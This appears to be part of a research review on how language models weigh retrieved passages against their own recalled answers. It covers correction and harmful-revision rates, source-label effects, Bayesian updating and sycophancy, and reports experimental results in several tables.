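The researchers read 100 of Mixtral's replacement errors on Natural Questions and judged that 23 of the answers were correct and another 42 were in the wrong format. Counting the 23 as right would raise the correction rate on that dataset from 77% to about 82%, and also counting the 42 would raise it to about 91%. Most of the other 35 were reading mistakes, such as misinterpreting a table or picking the wrong name from the passage.

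Stricter scoring would have made the models' correction rates much lower. When Kortukov's team also scored Llama2-7B by exact match and kept the questions on which its first answer didn't really conflict with the document, its correction rate on Natural Questions fell from about 80% to 39%, and its retention rate rose from 1.4% to 7.3%. Differences in scoring can therefore be larger than the effect of answering first. The gap between Kortukov's 77% and Ma's 59 to 68% on PopQA is not good evidence that answering first has an effect, since the studies also used different models, documents and instructions.

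### When the wrong answer is also in the passage

A model is more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer also appears in the document. In an example from Kortukov and colleagues, a model was asked who the main performer was at a Super Bowl halftime show. Without the document, it answered Beyoncé. When shown a document that named Coldplay as the headline act and Beyoncé as a special guest, it kept its answer.

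On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B was more likely to keep a wrong answer when the document mentioned that answer, a tendency Kortukov and colleagues call *parametric bias*. The model's wrong answer appeared in 8.9% of all the documents, but in 59.8% of those where the model kept it. By calculation, the model kept about 9% of the wrong answers that appeared in the document and 0.6% of those that didn't.

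These figures alone don't show that the mention causes the model to keep its answer, because a document that names several performers is also harder to read, and a question about the "main performer" is easier to get wrong. The researchers therefore changed the prompts in two ways. In one version, they masked the wrong answer by replacing its first token with a space. In the other, they added the wrong answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". The table shows the results for Llama2-7B.

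| Dataset | Kept wrong answer: original | Kept: answer masked | Kept: answer added | Corrected: original | Corrected: answer masked | Corrected: answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12.5% | 79.6% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 0.2% | 12.0% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 77.3% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 72.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 2.9% | 11.0% | 79.3% | 79.6% | 76.2% |
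| SearchQA | 2.2% | 0.7% | 6.6% | 61.5% | 60.9% | 60.5% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 72.8% |

Masking the wrong answer made the model keep it less often but didn't produce more right answers. The model mostly gave a different wrong answer instead, so it had probably misunderstood the document as well. Adding the wrong answer, even with a label marking it as irrelevant, had a larger effect, lowering the correction rate on SQuAD by 13 points.

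Part of that fall may come from adding any plausible name just before the question, rather than from the model favoring its parametric answer. Repeating the test with a wrong name the model had not given would separate the two effects.

A two-stage test always includes the model's first answer in the prompt, so the same effect may explain some of the model's apparent tendency to keep that answer.

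### Newer models and harder documents

Newer models also make mistakes when given the right document, especially when the answer depends on dates. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules, which the government often amends. GPT-5.2 averaged 35% from memory and 68% with the relevant documents. On questions that a single rule could settle, its score rose from 42% to 87%. Even with the documents, it scored 66% when it had to put events in order and 60% when it had to work out the date first.

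Sobhani and colleagues write in their abstract that models tend to follow a confident answer from memory over the official text. Their scores don't show this, because they don't measure whether a model's final answer matches its answer from memory. The closest task put a false statement about the rules in the prompt, and no model scored above 28%, even with the right documents. The models were trusting that false statement, which is a different failure from trusting their own memory.

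Some of models' resistance to correction remains unexplained. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models often fail to take in outside feedback on their answers, and it rules out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes. In ClashEval, however, more confident models followed the page less often, so confidence may matter more for simple facts than for the tasks in *Feedback Friction*.

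### Does a second answer raise accuracy overall?

Whether a second answer is worth asking for depends on the quality of the passages as well as the model's response to them. Three quantities extend the earlier accuracy formula, in which A is the share of right first answers:

- q is the chance that the passage supports the right answer.
- u is the share of wrong answers the model corrects when the passage is right.
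- h is the share of right answers the model loses when the passage is wrong.

The correction rate over all wrong answers is then q × u, and the harmful revision rate over all right answers is (1 − q) × h. Putting these into the formula gives the change in accuracy:

gain = (1 − A)qu − A(1 − q)h

This formula assumes that passages are equally likely to be right whether or not the model knows the answer. It also assumes that right passages never lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, that wrong passages never lead it to correct a wrong answer, and that u and h are the same for easy and hard questions.

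The gain is zero when

q = Ah ÷ [Ah + (1 − A)u]

Wu and colleagues' ClashEval results give GPT-4o a u of 0.903 and an h of 0.673, counting third answers as losses. Claude Opus has a u of 0.901 and an h of 0.415. The table shows how often passages must be right for each model to break even.

| Right first answers (A) | Break-even q, GPT-4o | Break-even q, Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 16% |
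| 50% | 43% | 32% |
| 70% | 63% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 81% |

Good passages help a model much less when it already gets 90% of answers right. If 95% of passages are right, the formula predicts that GPT-4o's accuracy would rise by 41 points if it starts at 50%, but by less than 6 points if it starts at 90%.

### Checking the formula against retrieved Wikipedia text

Mallen and colleagues' results for GPT-3 on PopQA can be used to check these assumptions. The researchers recorded whether each retrieved Wikipedia paragraph contained the answer. Their results imply that it did for about 63% of the questions GPT-3 could already answer without it, but only 31% of those it couldn't. The assumption that passage quality is independent of the model's knowledge is therefore wrong here.

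Two other assumptions held up better. Paragraphs that contained the answer turned only about 7% of right answers wrong, and paragraphs that lacked it led to corrections of only about 4% of wrong answers. The same counts give a u of about 0.74 and an h of about 0.68. This h is almost the same as GPT-4o's in ClashEval, although most of the paragraphs that lacked the answer probably made no false claim.

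Overall, 42% of the paragraphs contained the answer. With that single value for q, the formula predicts that retrieval corrects a wrong answer on 20% of all questions and turns a right answer wrong on 13%. The actual figures were 17% and 10%. Both predictions are 3 points too high, so the predicted net gain of 7 points happens to be right. With another search method, the errors might not cancel out.

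Right passages do more damage to some small models. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) makes a similar calculation for a model with 7 billion weights that knew 18.5% of the answers. Ordinary retrieval raised its accuracy by 8.0 points on questions it didn't know and lowered it by 51.2 points on those it did:

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

Even with passages chosen to contain the answer, the model lost 41.6 points on the questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and gained only 4.2 points overall. The scoring probably exaggerates this loss because it required an exact match. The model's original wording had matched on all of these questions, so changing "United States" to "USA" could count as a harmful revision.

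Ma and colleagues didn't show notes to models that were right at first, so their test doesn't give a value for h. Their PopQA results still show that a second answer would help these models. With the notes, Llama-3.1-8B corrected its answers to 44% of all questions. It had answered only 35% correctly at first, so its accuracy would have risen even if the notes had made every right answer wrong. The same is true of the other three models.

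The TruthfulQA results are less clear. The notes would raise Qwen3-8B's accuracy only if they caused it to change fewer than 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, the limit is 26%, and the limits for the other two models are between these.

### Well-known subjects

The formula helps explain why adding a retrieved paragraph can lower accuracy on questions about famous people and places, as Mallen and colleagues found for PopQA's most popular subjects. Large models can already answer many of these questions, so A is high.

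Maekawa and colleagues wrote 14,837 questions and measured the popularity of both the subject and the fact in each one. They counted how often Wikipedia introductions mentioned the subject, and how often they mentioned it together with the relationship in the question. Search worked worst for rarely mentioned facts about well-known subjects, where fewer than 60% of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A search for a famous name returns many pages, and most of them are about something else.

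For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered from memory that George H. W. Bush attended Yale. The search then returned a passage about his presidential library, which is on the campus of Texas A&M University, and the model changed its answer to "Texas A&M University". Everything in the passage was true, so a model can replace a correct answer with a wrong one even when Wikipedia is accurate.

Retrieval raised the accuracy of small and medium-sized models by up to 49.2%, but it helped GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less and sometimes lowered their accuracy. Every model improved when Maekawa and colleagues supplied passages that supported the right answer, so the losses came mainly from poor search results.

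One remedy is to search only when the model is unlikely to answer correctly without it. Mallen and colleagues set a popularity threshold for each type of question and searched only below it. This raised GPT-3's best accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points higher than any method that treated all questions alike. Larger models benefited most, because small models got too few answers right on their own for skipping the search to help. Maekawa's team used the counts of both subjects and facts in the same way and improved accuracy by up to 10.1%.

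Forcing a model to search can still produce a small net gain. When *Co-LMLM* forced its model to look up every answer, the model corrected 101 wrong PopQA answers and changed 63 correct ones to wrong. The net gain was 38 of 1,399 questions, or 2.7 percentage points.

### Using the first answer to guide the search

A model's first answer can also help retrieve better passages. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer without reasoning and then list the facts behind its answer as short triples. They used the triples to search a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then answered again with its first answer, the triples and the retrieved text in the prompt.

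In one example, the model gave the wrong college team, Penn State, for a football player named Bannan, and so wrongly linked him to the Big Ten Conference. The claim was still close enough that a search for it found text about his real team, Colorado, and its move to the Pac-12 Conference. The model then corrected its answer.

The method raised accuracy on all three sets of 500 questions, each of which required combining several facts.

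| Dataset | Right at first | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end | Correction rate | Harmful revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 127 | 66 | 45 | 148 | 17.7% | 35.4% |
| HotpotQA | 71 | 55 | 22 | 104 | 12.8% | 31.0% |
| MuSiQue | 13 | 42 | 4 | 51 | 8.6% | 30.8% |

The model lost about a third of its right answers on every dataset, and accuracy rose only because few of its first answers were right. At the rates of gaining and losing right answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a model that first got more than a third of the questions right would not improve by answering again. The scoring again required an exact match, so some of the lost answers may only have been reworded.

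Hiding the first answer and the triples from the final prompt lowered average accuracy from 20.2% to 14.4%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy was then 23.0%, lower than the 25.4% the model scored without any retrieved text. Sengupta and Wang suggest that the model can fall back on its first answer when the text is inconclusive. The triples may also have helped, since the experiment removed both together.

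The approach depends on the quality of the model's guess. When the model couldn't recall which 1940 film an actor had appeared in, it put placeholders in its triples, and the search returned text about the wrong film. A confident wrong guess could instead retrieve text that contains the wrong answer. For example, a search for evidence that Tchaikovsky composed a violin concerto will find plenty, because he did write one, even if that is the wrong answer to the question. Kortukov's models were most likely to keep a wrong answer when the text contained it.

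## How much do the instruction and the name of the source decide?

The same model can follow every false sentence or almost none, depending on the instruction about which source to use. The name attached to a claim also matters, but its effect varies widely between models, and repeating the claim can outweigh it. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of the Wikipedia label, so its effect has to be estimated from tests of other labels.

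### The same sentence under two instructions

Jeripity Venkata's study of answering first also tested the effect of instructions by giving the same five models 100 of the PopQA questions, each with its one-sentence false passage, under two prompts. One prompt told the model to answer only from the document and use no prior knowledge. The other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. Neither prompt contained an earlier answer. The table adds the follow rates from the larger experiment with 450 questions, where the prompt had no instruction.

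| Model | No instruction | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last column seems to leave out replies that matched neither answer. Jeripity Venkata also reports results by how famous the subject is, and those figures imply that GPT-5.5 and Claude each followed 5 of the 100 sentences, Gemini 6, Llama 41 and DeepSeek 63. The rates in the table fit these counts only if they exclude the replies that matched neither answer. If so, there were about 49 such replies from Gemini and 34 from Claude, and Claude would have given its trained answer about 61% of the time, not 92.4% as the paper states.

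Fame also mattered when the models were told to use their own knowledge. DeepSeek followed 76.5% of the false sentences about obscure subjects and 39.4% of those about famous ones, while Llama followed 55.9% and 27.3%. The other three models each followed 4 of the 34 sentences about obscure subjects and at most 1 of the 33 about famous ones.

The own-knowledge prompt both names the source to use and casts doubt on the document. A prompt that only warned about the document would show how much of the fall comes from doubt. It would also be closer to ordinary use, since people seldom supply a document and then ask a model to disregard it.

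Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction the most powerful variable in the study. That is true of four of the models, but answering first had a larger effect on DeepSeek. It lowered DeepSeek's follow rate by 42.6 points, while the own-knowledge instruction lowered it by 29, or 37 if all its replies are counted.

### Why a follow rate alone says little about a model

Without an instruction, most of the models behaved almost as they did when told to use only the document. They may have taken the question as a reading exercise. If a prompt contains the sentence "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" and then asks who directed *Supercock*, "David Nutter" is a reasonable answer if the question is about the text. A test that counts this answer as an error may be measuring how the model interpreted an unclear request rather than whether it believes the sentence.

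Two models can also look alike under one instruction and very different under another. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are 2.4 points apart in the first column and 65 points apart in the last. Part of the 65-point gap may come from knowledge, because GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the 450 questions correctly from memory and DeepSeek 40%. But Gemini followed far fewer of the false sentences than Llama did, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly (46%). The models therefore probably differ in how well they carry out an instruction to disregard text they are shown. A follow rate depends on that ability, on how strong the model's memory is, and on how the model interprets the task.

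### Instructions against a plausible passage

Telling a model to answer from its own knowledge works less well when the passage is convincing. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) built five tasks from the same facts, so that the passage was the right source to use in some tasks but not in others.

| Task | What the model has to do | Reply that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Copy the sentence that answers the question | The passage's answer |
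| Passage only | Answer from the passage, in its own words if necessary | The passage's answer |
| Memory only | Answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage | The model's own answer |
| Both sources | Report what it knows and what the passage states | Both answers |
| Retrieval | Read one passage on each side, with no instruction on which to prefer | Both answers |

The questions, each with more than one acceptable answer, came from two existing collections. One, WikiContradict, consists of real contradictions from Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues counted an answer as a model's own only if the model gave it under several wordings and rejected the alternative. They then used passages that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a rolling boulder, a plausible passage might attribute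 them to the gravity of Mars and an absurd one to a dance party.

On the memory-only task, GPT-5.2 chose its own answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. The instruction was the same in all three cases, so the differences came from the passage. When Sun and colleagues made the instruction stronger or weaker, the scores changed but the three conditions stayed in the same order.

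GPT-5.5 did much better with Jeripity Venkata's false sentences. The two studies used different models and questions, but a bare sentence naming a random director is also easier to dismiss than a well-written passage defending an answer that some real source supports. A Wikipedia article is more like that passage, so an instruction to rely on memory might protect a model from a mistaken article much less than the 6.1% suggests.

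The models failed in the opposite way on the passage-only task, where the prompt told them to rely only on the passage. All six did worse when the passage contradicted them. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that agreed with the model. The models had little trouble with contradictions when they only had to copy a sentence, so the difficulty seems to arise when they have to interpret the text.

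Sun and colleagues also extended the plausible passages with explanations of why the passage differed from the model's view. This made models rely on the passage more, which helped on the passage-only task and hurt on the memory-only one. To control for length, they repeated the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation. Repetition raised passage-only scores at least as much as the explanations did. Its effect on the memory-only task is unclear, because Sun and colleagues describe it as harmful in their introduction but report in their results section that it did not distract the models much. When models made mistakes on the tasks that called for both answers, they tended to give only the answer that occurred more often in the prompt.

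### Government, newspaper, person or social media account

To measure the effect of a source's name alone, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used fictional people, places, products and events, so that models could not answer from memory. Each prompt contained two tables about the same subject, identical except for one detail such as a person's nationality, and a question about which value was correct. The sources were also fictional and included government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users with names such as "@GrantedMortal7505".

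The researchers tested 13 models with downloadable weights and measured how far the sources' names moved the probability of an answer:

source preference = P(answer, with sources named) − P(answer, with no sources named)

Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 50% at first, and 65% when that answer is attributed to a government agency and the rival answer to a private person. The preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model already had for the answer itself. Each pair of tables was also shown in both orders, because many of the models favoured the table in one position.

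All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". They usually favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then people and social media users, and 11 models placed both government sources and newspapers above both people and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

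Having a source may matter more than which source it is. In Gemma 3 4B, a government agency had an advantage of 29.6 points over no source, but only 3.4 points over a social media account. This result comes from one small model, but it suggests that the label's reputation may not explain the whole difference between a labelled passage and an unlabelled one.

Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. When two social media accounts each had their own copy of a table, all the models favoured their version over the government's, with an average shift of 33.9 points. The shift was nearly as large, at 30.0 points, when the same account's table appeared twice. When a single table named both accounts in its heading, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models stayed with the government. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from the number of sources.

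A prompt that told models to weigh credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the untrained model gave without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government agency was compared with no source, and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency. The method also worked for kinds of sources missing from the training data.

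Asking a model which source it considers more credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the measured one but significantly stronger. In another 38, the stated preference was significant in the opposite direction.

In these tests, the models had not learned the facts and both values were equally believable, so only the source's name could decide between them. The name may have less influence when the source contradicts a fact that a model has learned well.

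### Experts, majorities and stated reliability

On real exam questions, a source's name can make a model give up a right answer, even without a passage. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added one sentence to multiple-choice questions, such as "A subject expert chose option X." They used 1,000 questions in each of five languages (English and four Indian languages). For each question, every source endorsed the same wrong option. The rates below cover only questions that the model answered correctly in a separate call without the added sentence. The last three columns give results for a source described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time.

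| Model | Expert | Majority | Another AI | Student | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 18.1% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

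Across all four models, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong option in 41.1% of cases when the option was credited to an expert, and in 12.5% when it was credited to a majority. This is the fairest comparison in the study because both English sentences use the verb "chose". The sentence about the student used "guessed", which may explain some of its weaker effect.

Gemma responded strongly to the stated reliability, Claude responded only when it was 90%, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen hardly responded at all. Qwen's pattern is hard to defend because it gave up right answers as readily for a source described as usually wrong as for one described as usually right. GPT-5.4's low rates look better but are not clearly a strength. It answered only 46% of the questions correctly on its own, so a source that really was right 90% of the time would deserve more weight than GPT-5.4 gave it.

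Naming an expert as the source raised accuracy when the expert was right. Accuracy was 49.2% without a hint, 73.8% when the prompt attributed the right option to a majority, and 84.9% when the prompt attributed that option to an expert. A more authoritative label can therefore raise both the correction rate and the harmful revision rate.

The 41.1% figure is probably too high for ordinary questions in English. It pools five languages, and the English questions were easier. Averaged over the expert, majority, AI and student sentences, models gave up between 3.8% and 14.6% of their right answers in English, compared with up to 35.7% in the other languages. Many of the right answers were also probably guesses, because the models had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and could not decline to answer. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often a neutral extra sentence led models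 to the same wrong option, so the smallest rates in the table may just be chance variation.

These models answered in separate calls and weren't shown their earlier answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) report in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that more credible sources also had more influence in conversations where the model had already answered.

### What the word "Wikipedia" adds

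The ideal test would show models the same paragraph labelled as Wikipedia, another encyclopedia or a forum post, or with no label. The closest published test is *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), which used documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, each with a web address. GPT-4o wrote each document in the style of its site, so the style changed along with the address. In one task, a reliable and an unreliable document gave slightly different figures, and the prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models failed to give the reliable document's figure when the other document was attributed to Reddit.

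| Model | Britannica against Reddit | *New York Times* against Reddit | Wikipedia against Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7% | 45.8% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 33.8% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0% | 12.7% | 29.3% |
| o4-mini | 1.5% | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| o3 | 1.5% | 5.0% | 3.5% |

Four of the five models did about as well with Wikipedia as with Britannica, or better. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse with Wikipedia, although some of its errors were "I don't know" replies, which count as errors here. A model might well hesitate between Wikipedia and Reddit if it considers both to be written by volunteers. We can't tell from these results whether the label or the writing made the difference. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used pairs of real news articles, which are more alike in style, the models they compared made more mistakes.

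The label had little effect when the model had only one document to answer from. In another task, the prompt contained a single unreliable source, such as fan fiction, along with irrelevant text. The prompt also included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model lacked reliable information. o3 still repeated the unreliable figure at least 99% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, did so in 37 to 71% of cases depending on the source. In a two-stage test, the model can keep its own first answer instead of using the passage, so a label may matter more there.

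Older studies of style disagree. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) presented false information as tweets, blog posts, news reports or research papers, and accuracy fell steadily as the format became more authoritative. But in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), edits such as adding scientific references or a more objective tone did not make a paragraph more convincing, and sometimes made it less so. Making the paragraph more relevant to the question did make it more convincing. The earlier study changed the whole genre of the text, while the later one edited existing web pages, so a document's apparent origin might matter even if adding references or an objective tone does not.

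*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular real-world sources sometimes completely outweighed the content, and that simple prompts often failed to remove these preferences. The preferences also varied with the model and the setting, so the name "Wikipedia" may not affect a model's answers in the same way as "government agency" or "expert".

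The effect of the Wikipedia label therefore has to be inferred from the effects of other labels. The label probably makes models somewhat more likely to accept a passage than if it were attributed to a forum or had no source, but how much more is unknown. The effect could be small because models have trained on Wikipedia and may recognise its style, or even the article itself, without a label. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes a prompt that attributes misleading statements to a named source, such as a biography in the journal *Nature*. An experimenter could measure the effect of the Wikipedia label by naming Wikipedia as the source in that prompt.

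### What a two-stage prompt should state

The second message should make clear that the question is about the world, not the passage. It could read: "Here is a passage that may or may not be correct. What is the most likely answer to the question?" This wording allows for disagreement without encouraging it. "Reference note", the name Ma and colleagues gave their Wikipedia paragraphs, implies authority, while Jeripity Venkata's "New source disagrees" points out the conflict. Either phrase could change the result, so true and false passages need the same wording.

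Two extra runs would make the follow rate easier to interpret. The first would instruct the model to use only the passage, to measure how often it can find the passage's answer. The second would instruct it to use only its own knowledge, to measure how often it can still give its first answer with the passage in view. If a model fails in the second run, it may not be revising its answers under the neutral instruction because it judges the passage to be better.

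Any description of the passages' reliability in the prompt should be accurate. If half the passages are false but are labeled as coming from a trusted encyclopedia, a model that follows them is acting reasonably on bad information from the experimenter. The label should stay the same across conditions, but models respond to labels so differently that one label isn't enough to compare them. Running the test twice, once with "Wikipedia" as the source and once with no source, would show whether the ranking of models depends on the name.

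The passage should appear only once, and its true and false versions should name their answers equally often. Otherwise, an effect of repetition could look like a preference between sources. Researchers should also check how often the model's first reply states its answer, since a long reply may repeat it several times.

The grader also needs a clear instruction. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading of 50 free-text replies with human grading. Agreement (kappa) was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans and 0.90 among the humans. One passage recommended motor oil for toothache, and GPT-4o marked a reply wrong because the advice was dangerous, although the reply followed the passage. A grader that measures the follow rate should therefore judge only whether the reply matches the passage, and a separate step should check whether the answer is true.

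## Is deferring to a source sycophancy or sound updating?

Deferring to a passage is sound when the passage is reliable enough to outweigh the model's confidence in its own answer. Giving the passage more weight than the evidence for it warrants is a fault, but the word "sycophancy" fits only if a person's opinion or wish adds to the effect. Experiments from 2026 suggest that models defer to users and to documents partly because of the same general tendency, and that training a model as an assistant also makes it more likely to drop an answer when a user objects.

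### How far a contrary source should move an answer

Bayes' rule, the basis of Kumaran and colleagues' ideal observer, can also serve as a standard for passages. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model and a source pick different ones. The odds on the model's answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that the source's answer is right. If the source is right with probability a, then

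odds after reading = odds before reading × (1 − a) ÷ a

A model that is 80% sure of its answer starts with odds of 4 to 1. If a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts that answer, the odds are multiplied by 1/9. The new odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, so the model should switch. A model that is 95% sure starts at 19 to 1 and ends at 19 to 9, or 68%, so it should keep its answer but with less confidence.

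The table shows how sure the model should be of its first answer after a source contradicts it.

| Confidence before reading | Source right 70% of the time | Source right 90% of the time | Source right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 14% | 4% |
| 80% | 63% | 31% | 11% |
| 95% | 89% | 68% | 37% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% | 75% |

The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is accurate and that its mistakes are unrelated to the source's. Models train on Wikipedia, so they probably share some of its mistakes. Take 100 questions on which the model is 80% sure and the source is 90% accurate. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 2 questions, only the model is right on 8 and only the source is right on 18. The model is therefore right in 8 of 26 disagreements, which is the 31% in the table. If both were wrong on 6 questions, only the model would be right on 4 and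 only the source on 14, so the model would be right in 4 of 18 disagreements, or 22%. Shared mistakes make the more accurate of the two even more likely to be right when they disagree.

The result is similar for open questions, which have many possible answers, if the source's mistakes tend to be answers that the model also rates as plausible. A model has better grounds to keep its own answer when it rates the source's answer as far less likely than an ordinary mistake. This is why it was reasonable for GPT-4o to reject 300 mg as a daily dose of olanzapine in ClashEval.

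### Why a good update can end in a wrong answer

The model that is 80% sure should switch, even though switching will replace a right answer with a wrong one in 31% of such disagreements. Shapira and colleagues therefore judge an update by the evidence available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is correct. The model has no access to the correct answer at that point, and good evidence sometimes supports a wrong one.

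The harmful revision rate, in contrast, measures results. A model that reasonably trusts encyclopedias will have a high rate in a test where every passage is false, even though its policy would serve it well with real articles. The correction rate has the opposite weakness. If a model has good grounds for another answer but switches to B after a user says "I think it's B" without giving a reason, the test counts a correction whenever B is right.

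To judge whether the update itself was sound, we need to know how confident the model was before it read the passage, and we need a fair estimate of how reliable the passage is. Few of the experiments on Wikipedia text provide both.

### How reliable is Wikipedia?

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from the November 2024 English Wikipedia. Their AI system, CLAIRE, searched the rest of the encyclopedia for statements that contradicted each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed a contradiction for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval: 1.6 to 5.0%).

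The 3.3% is a lower bound on contradictions, because CLAIRE can miss some. It is not an error rate, because the sampled statement in a conflict may be the correct one, and a mistake that appears only once, or in the same form everywhere, contradicts nothing. In one conflict, a summary table dated the title of Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, while the article's text dated it to 1515. The first duke was born in 1492, so an editor probably entered the wrong date.

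Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, including 5.6% for mathematics and 17.7% for history. Every subject rate in their main text is above the overall rate of 3.3%, so the subject rates are hard to reconcile with the overall one. History articles plausibly contain more contradictions, but the exact rates deserve little weight.

Suppose, for illustration, that Wikipedia is right 97% of the time on facts like those in PopQA. A model should then keep an answer that Wikipedia contradicts only if it is more than 97% sure. Few answers in these experiments warrant that much confidence, since models often got half or more of the PopQA questions wrong from memory. Models should therefore usually follow a real article about the right subject.

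Whether deferring is sound depends on how reliably the passage answers the question, which depends on the search as well as on Wikipedia's accuracy. The page on George H. W. Bush's presidential library was accurate, but it was poor evidence about where Bush had studied. In an experiment that alters half its passages, reliability is 50% however accurate Wikipedia is.

Contradictions affect the answer keys too. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of the answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have one answer each, conflict with something else in Wikipedia. So do 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking set. A test based on Wikipedia may therefore count a few sound answers as errors.

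### Do models update as the rule requires?

Models often depart from Bayes' rule, even when experimenters calculate the ideal update from the models' own probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues found, for example, that Gemma overreacted to contrary advice. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) reports other examples from experiments using medical records.

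They gave each of seven models some of a patient's measurements, such as age and blood glucose, and asked whether the patient had diabetes. They took the probability that the model assigned to "true" as its initial belief. In a second turn, they revealed the remaining measurements and recorded the new probability. They also asked how likely those measurements would be in a person with diabetes and in one without it. Bayes' rule combines these estimates with the initial belief to give the probability the model should have reached.

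The average squared gap between the model's new probability and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. The square root gives a typical gap of about 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for the worst model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The extra evidence also made every model except GPT-4o worse at predicting the diagnosis.

These gaps may overstate the problem. The models had to answer with a single letter, and that letter's probability may be a poor measure of how strongly they believe the answer. The models may also be bad at estimating how common a set of measurements is, which would make the calculated probability wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

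Bayes' rule also implies that a model should defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones. Pal and colleagues tested this by telling models that their answers were incorrect. They gave a model +1 if it always defended its answers more often as its confidence rose, and −1 if it always defended them less often. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama scored −0.89 when they measured its confidence by token probabilities, but +0.64 when they measured it by agreement among repeated answers. Whether a model seems to follow Bayes' rule in this respect can therefore depend on how researchers measure its confidence.

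### Two explanations of deference

An older explanation traces sycophancy to the way developers train assistants. In preference training, people compare replies, a rating model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that the model rates highly. If people favour replies that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree. The best-known case for this explanation is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants. It also found that matching a person's views was one of the best predictors of which reply that person would prefer. Both people and rating models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one.

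Shapira and colleagues argue that this account puts too much emphasis on the user's approval. Models also accept claims from textbooks, strangers and software tools, and often they should. On this view, models generally revise their answers based on whatever is in the prompt, and *factual sycophancy*, in which a model adopts a user's unsupported false belief, is one way this goes wrong. The user's word is evidence, but the model gives it too much weight.

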